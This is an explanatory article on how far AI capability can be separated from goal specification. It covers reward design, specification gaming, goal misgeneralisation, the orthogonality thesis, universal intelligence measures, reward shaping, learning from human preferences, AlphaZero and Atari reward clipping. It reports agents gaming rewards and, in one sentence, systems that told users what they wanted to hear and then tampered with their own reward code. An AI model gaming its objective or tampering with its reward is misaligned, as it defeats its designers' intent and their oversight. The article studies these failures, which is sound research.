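# How far AI capability can be separated from specifying goals: games, perception, driving and benchmark design

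## What do capability and goal specification mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is useful only if it does something well and people want that thing done. *Capability* is how well a system achieves goals, over a stated range of goals and conditions. A chess program, for example, may play very well across chess positions but be unable to do laundry. *Goal specification* is everything people do to tell a system what counts as success, whether they write a formula, label photographs, type an instruction, set a test or judge the results by eye. Researchers disagree about whether making a system more capable and specifying its goal are separate jobs. The answer affects how people train and score AI systems and how they divide up the research.

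Current usage tends to treat capability and goal specification as two concepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them in specific conditions. It defines alignment separately, as the propensity of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Separate definitions don't imply that anyone can build or measure a system's abilities apart from its goals, just as speed and direction are defined separately but nothing can move without going in some direction.

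### A robot that collects dirt

A small example from Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), illustrates most of the vocabulary. A robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation. A sensible policy for this robot is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square.

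Suppose the owners want a clean floor. That is the *intended goal*, meaning what designers or users want, whether or not they have written it down. Machines have no desires of their own, as Russell and Norvig point out, so the standard of success starts in the mind of a designer or user, and someone has to put it into the machine. The owners might give the robot one point for every piece of dirt it collects. The rule that sets these points is a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step of behaviour. *Training* repeatedly adjusts the robot's policy so that the total rises. Dirt collected is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the clean floor. To compare several makes of robot, the owners could send each one through the same ten rooms and count the pieces it collects. This would be a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it would use the same proxy as the training.

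Russell and Norvig warn that with a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get". A robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it collects can clean up, dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. If there are two squares, each with one piece of dirt, and the robot has eight steps, a robot that sucks, moves, sucks and then rests earns 2 points and leaves both squares clean. A robot that stays on one square, alternately sucking up the dirt and emptying its bin, earns 4 points and leaves both squares dirty.

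The textbook fixes this by awarding one point for each clean square at each step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. The tidy robot now scores 14 and the bin-emptier 4, counting after every step and leaving out the deduction. Russell and Norvig draw the general rule that designers should reward the state of the world they want, rather than the behaviour they imagine will produce it. The better measure still depends only on average cleanliness. A floor that is half clean all day earns the same as one that is spotless until noon and filthy afterwards, and the owners may well care which they get.

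### The standard model

Russell and Norvig use the name *standard model* for the arrangement in which people supply a fully specified objective and the machine optimises it. Stuart Russell has a shorter version in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, people supply a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The system then learns a policy that makes the expected value of

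r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Nothing in the expression depends on what the rewards are for. The same learning method will serve for a robot that collects dirt and for one that scatters it, once somebody rewrites r.

The pattern extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility or some measure of welfare. Within AI, Stanford CS221's *Lecture 1* presents the separation of the "what" from the "how" as a major theme of the university's AI course. Its example is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which required a machine to pass for a human in written conversation but left the method open.

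Something still has to supply the objective. In chess the rules do this by fixing what counts as winning, so a programmer can spend all the effort on play. Russell and Norvig contrast this with a self-driving car that is meant to reach its destination safely. Every road carries some risk of injury, and a car with strict safety as its goal would have to stay in the garage, so somebody must decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress. Russell and Norvig conclude that the standard model is probably wrong for the long run, because it assumes a complete objective, which people can seldom supply outside artificial tasks. They would rather have machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it.

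The contrast shows that some objectives are much harder to write down than others, but it does not yet show that the objective and the ability depend on each other. In theory, an engineer could build a car that steers well without agreeing with anyone on how much risk is acceptable, or could settle that question and still have a car that cannot hold its lane.

Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, divided the field somewhat differently. Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a rough summary rather than a transcript, reports his view that an intelligent system predicts its environment, acts on those predictions, and has and executes complex goals. Amodei said research had mostly served prediction and action. He thought this made sense, since many difficult problems have goals that are very simple to state, such as recognising handwriting, winning at Go or classifying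 the subject of an image. He wanted more research effort on problems where people would know a good solution when they saw one but could not code it as a reward function.

In the standard model, the objective comes from outside and intelligence is whatever pursues it, whereas Amodei counts dealing with complex goals as part of intelligence. His third heading, complex goals, overlaps with the other two because executing a complex goal takes prediction and action.

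### Four meanings of "separable"

People who argue over whether capability can be separated from goals often mean different things by the claim, and evidence for one version may not support another.

Separability in principle is the claim that a system could exist with any combination of capability level and goal. For example, a brilliant planner could have the goal of making floors clean or of making them dirty. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how people build AI today.

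Separability in training concerns how a system acquires its ability and its goal. If it can acquire them separately, developers can make it capable and then direct it to a goal of their choice, or replace the goal and keep the skill. The dirt-collecting robot is a doubtful case because a single stream of reward shaped both how it cleans and what it pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) suggest that, roughly, capability in such a system corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward.

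Every score counts something as success, so separability in measurement depends on how much the result would change if people counted something else. For the two robots, the change reverses the ranking. The bin-emptier wins 4 to 2 on dirt collected but loses 14 to 4 on clean squares. One might reply that the bin-emptier could have cleaned both squares, and at least one definition of capability supports this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally calls a model capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, relative to training from scratch. This definition includes skills that a system has but does not display, which an ordinary benchmark score may miss.

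Capability and goal specification are separable in research effort if some people can improve methods of learning and planning while others work on goals, without either group needing the other's results. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, divide the making of a well-behaved agent into algorithm design and reward design. They write that when researchers use Atari video games only to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether the agent succeeds through a loophole, but it does matter when somebody wants the task itself done.

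Someone could accept that any ability can in principle serve any goal and still deny that current training methods teach an ability without also fixing much of the goal.

### Wrong goals and missing skills

A system may fail to do what people wanted because they specified the goal badly, because it learned the wrong thing from the specification, or because it lacked the ability.

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the proxy while failing the intended goal, as the bin-emptying robot does. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers wanted an agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They attribute such behaviour to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, since the algorithm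 did find a way to get the reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the idea precisely in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. A proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected return on the proxy can never decrease the expected return on the true reward. If the true reward is the number of clean squares, a proxy that gives a reward per piece of dirt is hackable, because switching from the tidy policy to the bin-emptying one raises the proxy return from 2 to 4 but cuts the true return from 14 to 4.

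*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can happen even when the specification has no flaw. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still handling the obstacles competently. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

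An agent that lacks ability behaves differently from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, and Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single system. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as skilfully as before and followed the anti-expert, although it could observe that it was losing reward. This brought a large negative reward,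 whereas acting at random would usually have brought 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

Shah and colleagues turn the contrast into a test of behaviour alone, which does not require the system to represent or desire a goal. In the new setting, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Langosco and colleagues use a statistical version. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation if the pursuit of some reward explains the agent's movements better than a fixed rule that optimises nothing, yet the reward is low. Their version does not require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, whereas Shah and colleagues' stricter definition counts an inability to do so as a failure of capability.

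Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell a wrong goal from a lack of capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a warning that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure, so that an observer sees only the failure. In one ambiguous example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns for the model to ask about. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. The researchers interpreted this as a misgeneralised goal, to query the user at least once, but a sceptic could as easily say that the model had failed to understand the task.

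Flawed specification and bad generalisation can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a case in which developers trained AI systems in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function.

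It matters whether a failure comes from poor capability or a wrong goal, because the fixes differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to estimate how much reward those results will earn. Better predictions will help if the system fails because it predicts poorly, but they may make things worse if its reward estimates are skewed, because the system will then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

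## Can a system's ability be separated from its goal in principle?

If a planner uses one model to predict events and another to score them, an engineer could apparently replace the scoring model without changing the predictive one. The best-known argument that ability can be separated from goals extends this idea to every possible mind.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that a system with nearly any level of intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph.

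Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. He observes that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A planner ranks plans against some standard, and changing the standard changes the ranking but not the search method. The argument also needs a premise about motivation, because someone might object that a very intelligent system would discover moral truths that would change what it wants. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomes this view but doesn't depend on it. Even if Hume is wrong, a system could have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

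Whether ability can be separated from goals depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Anyone who counts wisdom about ends as part of intelligence will reject Bostrom's definition, but they still have to decide whether skill at planning can exist without that wisdom.

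Reinforcement learning can serve any goal, because the method stays the same whatever the rewards are for. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that seeks the least reward into one that seeks the most. Getting the least reward possible therefore takes as much skill as getting the most. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong uses AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, to defend a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it can take essentially any goal, and Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could too.

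An algorithm that accepts any reward function need not produce a system that has this reward as its goal. For example, the agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level instead. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes training as selection, which favours motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Several motivations may do this equally well. Bostrom claims only that combinations of ability and goal are possible, and warns that people who know how to build a superintelligence may still find it hard to give it a chosen goal. He also allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

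The LessWrong wiki distinguishes this claim about possibility from a strong form of the thesis, which is that making an intelligent agent pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to reach the goal. It supports the strong form with the example of an alien who credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either.

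*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating an argument that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible as a reason to expect almost no relationship between the two. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that among agents that have to survive, compete and improve themselves, goals that call for more intelligence and more options have an advantage over goals that don't. If so, some combinations would be rare, although none would be impossible.

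### Do goals and concepts develop together?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She takes it to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a program for its goal, plus a constant. She also rejects the opposite view, "diagonality", on which goals converge as intelligence grows, because something like a paperclip maximiser seems coherent to her. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change a system's values without making all systems' values the same, and that minds don't divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds goals.

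Taylor's argument from concepts is the most relevant to goal specification. People have to state a goal in terms of some list of what exists, and more intelligent agents revise that list. Suppose the vacuum robot's only categories are "clean square" and "dirty square", and it later learns about bacteria and airborne dust. It is then unclear how the old reward function should score a square with no crumbs but plenty of bacteria, so someone or something must decide what the goal meant. Taylor thinks the known methods for translating old goals into new concepts distort those goals. She compares the problem to relativity, which does not simply add detail to Newton's physics. She says she would change her mind if somebody found a satisfactory translation.

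Taylor also argues that behaviour does not reveal how much of a choice comes from belief and how much from value. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at one in three, rates a soaking at 6 units of harm and rates carrying an umbrella on a dry day at 2. Ben puts the chance at one in two and rates a soaking at 3, but agrees about the umbrella. Ann expects a harm of 2 from leaving the umbrella at home and 4/3 from taking it. Ben expects 3/2 from leaving it and 1 from taking it. Both take it, and both would switch to leaving it at home if the harm of carrying it on a dry day rose above 3. An observer can't tell from these choices whether Ann and Ben differ only in their beliefs or also in their values. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and it doesn't rule out a machine whose designers store its reward function in a separate file.

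One reader replied to Taylor that the weak thesis survives, since an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal stated in concepts that closely match reality. That reply seems right about what is possible. Taylor casts doubt on the weak thesis, but most of her arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely. How natural a combination is may also depend on the goal. A stronger chess player does not need to reinterpret checkmate, whereas a robot that learns more about dirt may have to reinterpret "clean". Nobody in the exchange measured this effect. Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean independence, and a reader suggested 60. Taylor admitted that it was unclear what her number described.

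### A measure of ability over all goals

If almost any goal can go with almost any ability, it would be useful to measure ability without favouring one goal. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They did not want to build a goal into each agent, which would limit it to that goal, or to explain the goal in words, which would require the agent to understand language. Their environments instead send the agent a reward along with its other observations. Their measure is

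Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the chance of each next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the chance of each observation and reward after any history of actions.
- Σ adds up the results over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
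- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit, so that a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

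The formula has no separate symbol for a goal, because the environment determines when the agent gets a reward. A maze with a reward at the exit and the same maze with the reward at the entrance are two environments, and the sum includes both. The measure therefore averages over goals as well as physical settings.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays superb chess but scores very low because it can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They concede that their measure is a definition, not a usable test, because no program can calculate K in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness studied how to turn the measure into a practical test and tried a prototype on several artificial agents.

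### The reference-machine objection

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One general-purpose computer can imitate another with a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by no more than a constant number of bits. For many purposes this hardly matters, but in Legg and Hutter's sum each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

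Leike and Hutter show that changing the reference machine can take an agent from the highest possible score to nearly zero. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. But a different reference machine can put 99% of the total weight on a single environment, one that gives no reward forever after AIXI's chosen first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every policy a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close to the highest possible as one likes.

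The reference machine gives weight to whole environments, physics included, but the choice of reward rule alone is enough to overturn the ranking. The rigged environment can show every agent the same blank screen and differ from a harmless environment only in which action it rewards.

Another option is to drop the weights and call one agent more capable than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that no agent ranks above any other by this definition. Whenever two policies behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first policy's choice at the point where they first differ and punishes the alternative, and another environment does the reverse. A ranking of agents over all computable environments therefore has to give some goals more weight than others or leave some out.

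This is far from showing that claims about ability are arbitrary. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their constructions unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people kept to simple machines. They gave no proof, and Leike and Hutter report that the most notable attempt to single out a natural machine failed. Narrowing the range of goals helps more. Among environments that reward winning at chess, one program may beat another from every starting position, and so rank higher however those positions are weighted. A measure of ability can avoid favouring a single goal, but someone still has to choose which goals to include, and the wider the range, the more the weights may matter.

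Prediction depends less on the choice of reference machine. If the machine changes, a predictor that weights hypotheses by simplicity makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, as long as some program generates the sequence. This difference fits the argument about goals, because a prediction task already defines success as getting the next item right. Leike and Hutter give another reason, which is that a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent that never tries an action may never learn what reward it would have earned.

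Later work has changed the weights, but it still requires a choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that Legg and Hutter's score depends almost entirely on environments whose programs are at most 100 bits long, although almost all environments need longer ones. Its alternative treats environments as voters in an election between two agents. Many rules could decide which group of voters wins, and someone has to pick one.

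### Rewards that state a goal and rewards that teach

In practice, a reward function often both specifies what the designers want and helps the system learn how to achieve it. A robot that earns a reward only at the end of a long corridor may wander for hours before it earns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, as they often do for self-driving cars. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can accidentally change the goal.

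Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives a number to each state, such as a robot's position. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

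[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later intermediate terms, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. In a task that ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. In both cases the added reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run starts and not on what the robot does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the same policies remain optimal.

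In a simple example, a robot starts on the first square of a four-square corridor. It can step left or right, and it earns 10 points on reaching the fourth square, where the run ends. If γ is 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of steps still to go, the squares have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step right earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 extra points, and stepping back from the second square to the first loses 0.7 points. A cruder scheme would instead add 4 points for every step right and subtract nothing for a step left.

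| What the robot does | Exit reward only | With the potential | With 4 points per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the exit | 8.1 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Steps back once, then walks to the exit | 6.6 | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| Shuttles for ever between the second and third squares | 0 | 3.0 | 22.9 |

The potential adds exactly 3 points to each row, while the crude bonus reverses their order and makes never leaving the best policy. Ng and colleagues give a real example of a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start.

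Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential form makes a worse policy score best in some task. Whether this happens depends on the task. In this corridor, the direct walk would still have been the best policy with a bonus of 1 point per step right. But without the potential form, a designer who knows nothing more about the task has no guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

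A good potential can contain a great deal of skill. Suppose the designer sets the potential of each square to the best return available from there, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 for the first three squares and 0 for the exit. Every step right then earns a total of exactly 0 and every step left earns less, so a robot that looks only one step ahead will walk straight out. The designer has solved the task and put the solution into the reward without changing the goal. Some learners keep a running estimate of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that starting those estimates at values taken from the potential leads to the same updates throughout learning as adding the shaping rewards, so this kind of shaping acts like prior knowledge.

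Within a reward function, then, teaching can be separated from the goal in an exact sense. But the guarantee covers only the policies that are best in the long run, and a real learner may stop well before it finds one. Two robots with different potentials and limited practice may end up behaving differently, even though their goals are formally the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the theorem by describing every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies in a given task. Someone who sees only ideal behaviour can't tell which of these reward functions produced it, although watching behaviour across several tasks can narrow them down.

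### Learning the goal from human judgements

The shaping theorem assumes that somebody has written down the true reward. *Reward modelling* is for cases where nobody can, but people can recognise good behaviour. Jan Leike and colleagues set it out as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). One part of the system learns from human feedback what to achieve, and another learns how to achieve it.

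The method had already worked in simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, hid the reward from the learning agent and showed people pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to assign rewards that would explain the choices. If it gives the two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

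e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The agent meanwhile trained on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. As the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes, people needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

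On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to the performance of agents trained on the real reward. People also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned substantially in most games but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level.

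In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons scored higher than one that used the same learning algorithm but was trained on the game score itself. Passing other cars earns points, but an agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes any. Christiano and colleagues explain the result by saying that the human judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent made some progress towards passing, which gave it something to learn from. The evidence is thin, since they ran the human version once per game, and a different algorithm trained on the score did about as well. Still, the explanation fits the shaping theorem's distinction between a goal and the help given in reaching it, because the judges were supposed to specify only the goal but also gave some help. That help need not take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the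 same.

The reward model's training data also depends on what the agent can do, even if the two have separate networks. In another experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that no judge has seen, so the reward model needs new judgements to cover them.

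In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues showed Atari agents how to play from the outset by first training them to imitate human demonstrations. They also used the demonstrations to train the reward model, always labeling the human clips as better than the agent's own. Developers of language models have since adopted the method on a large scale, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips. The problem seen in Pong also occurs with language models, which can learn to write answers that a fixed reward model scores too highly if they train against it for too long.

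## Why do games seem to separate playing well from choosing the goal?

A chess program does not need a reward model, because the rules already determine who has won. Chess and Go are the clearest cases in which people can give a machine a complete goal. A few lines of code can check the result of any finished game with very little computation. A program can't win without achieving the intended goal, since any legal checkmate is a win, however odd the play before it.

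### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from nothing but the rules and the results of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search then explores likely continuations and returns better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the program records the result z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

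(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If the network forecasts 0.6 and the program then loses, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, but if it wins the penalty is 0.16. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the parameters small. The goal enters only through z, so reversing the sign of z would train a player that tried to lose.

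Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) using the same method and almost identical settings. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against the champion shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 to 40. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had designed, such as king safety and pawn structure, whereas AlphaZero learned what tends to lead to a win. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

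This was possible because a program could check the result of each game without human judgement. Training used about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, and each came with the final result of its game. By contrast, the Atari agents that learned from human comparisons had 5,500 judgements per game.

AlphaZero is good evidence that one learning method can serve many goals, but weaker evidence that a trained system can switch goals. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game. They did not test whether a trained chess network would keep its skill if someone changed what counted as winning.

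Even in chess, someone has to make a small decision about the goal, because the rules determine which games are draws but not how much a draw is worth to the player. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, maximised its probability of winning, which is enough in Go if every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero maximised its expected score instead, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Under this scoring, a guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing are both worth 0. In a tournament that gave three points for a win and one for a draw, the draw would be worth 1 point and the gamble 1.5 on average, so a sensible player would gamble.

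### The score on the screen

Many Atari video games continue until the player runs out of lives, with a score on the screen instead of a winning position like checkmate. Researchers have used 57 Atari games as a standard test of learning methods, with the increase in score as the reward. The score therefore stands in for playing well, both in training and when the methods are compared.

A thousand points may be a triumph in one game and trivial in another, so researchers put the scores on a common scale. The *human-normalised score*, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, use to compare their agents, is

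(agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random. Suppose that a random player scores 200, the human 4,200 and the agent 3,200. The agent gets 3,000 / 4,000, or 75%. A score of 100% means that it matched the human.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls the usual human baseline in this formula a beginner, and uses the formula to score human world records. The median record comes to about 4,400%, which in the invented game would be a score of 176,200. Rainbow, a well-known agent of the period, had a median of about 200%. An agent could therefore beat the "human" level in most games and still be far below the best people.

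The formula also leaves out how the agent earned its points and how long it had to earn them. Van Hasselt and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes of play, compared with 5 minutes in an earlier evaluation, and a cautious player that stays alive may gain more from the extra time than a reckless one. Researchers must also combine 57 percentages into one number. If an agent gets 50%, 90% and 3,000% on three games, its median is 90% and its mean is 1,047%. Choosing between the median and the mean means deciding how much one very high score should count, much like choosing the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure.

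### How clipping changed the goal

DQN, the DeepMind system that made these games a popular test, learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Its designers wanted the same settings to work for every game. But larger rewards cause larger changes to the network during training, so settings that suit a game that awards single points can fail in one that awards thousands. The designers therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

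Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where every reward already lies in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns up to 1,600, but the clipped reward is 1 for both. Ten pellets score 250 points, far fewer than a 1,600-point ghost, but this engineering fix reverses the order by making the pellets worth 10 and the ghost 1. Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same after such a change.

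Van Hasselt and colleagues compared an improved DQN that used clipped rewards with two versions that used the real points. The first version had no other change, and the size of its training updates varied by more than a factor of a million between games, so no single setting could suit them all. The second used their new method, Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network learns to predict and adjusts the network's last layer to compensate. This keeps the updates to a manageable size without changing what the points are worth.

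The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference in human-normalised score was only +0.4%, though the mean difference was +34%. Scores in some games changed much more than the median. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent began to hunt ghosts and scored more. Its scores also rose dramatically in Gopher and Centipede, and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

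Time Pilot is the oddest case, because the agent trained on the real points scored lower than the one trained on clipped rewards. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 decisions away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, and in practice they planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. The final test added up points over a whole game without discounting.

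Two engineering choices, clipping and the discount, gave the agents a different goal from the one researchers graded them on. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a common practice that designers use to make learning simpler. It worked as well as it did partly by luck. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

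The way people write a goal can also determine how much an agent learns. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best in theory, but it can ruin training in practice. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports an experiment in which one agent had to learn all 57 games. Without Pop-Art, its median human-normalised score was about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with the real points. With Pop-Art, it scored 110% and 101% respectively. Better engineering removed most of the dependence on how the goal was written, which favours the view that playing well can be separated from choosing the goal, though not without work.

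### The boat that never finished the race

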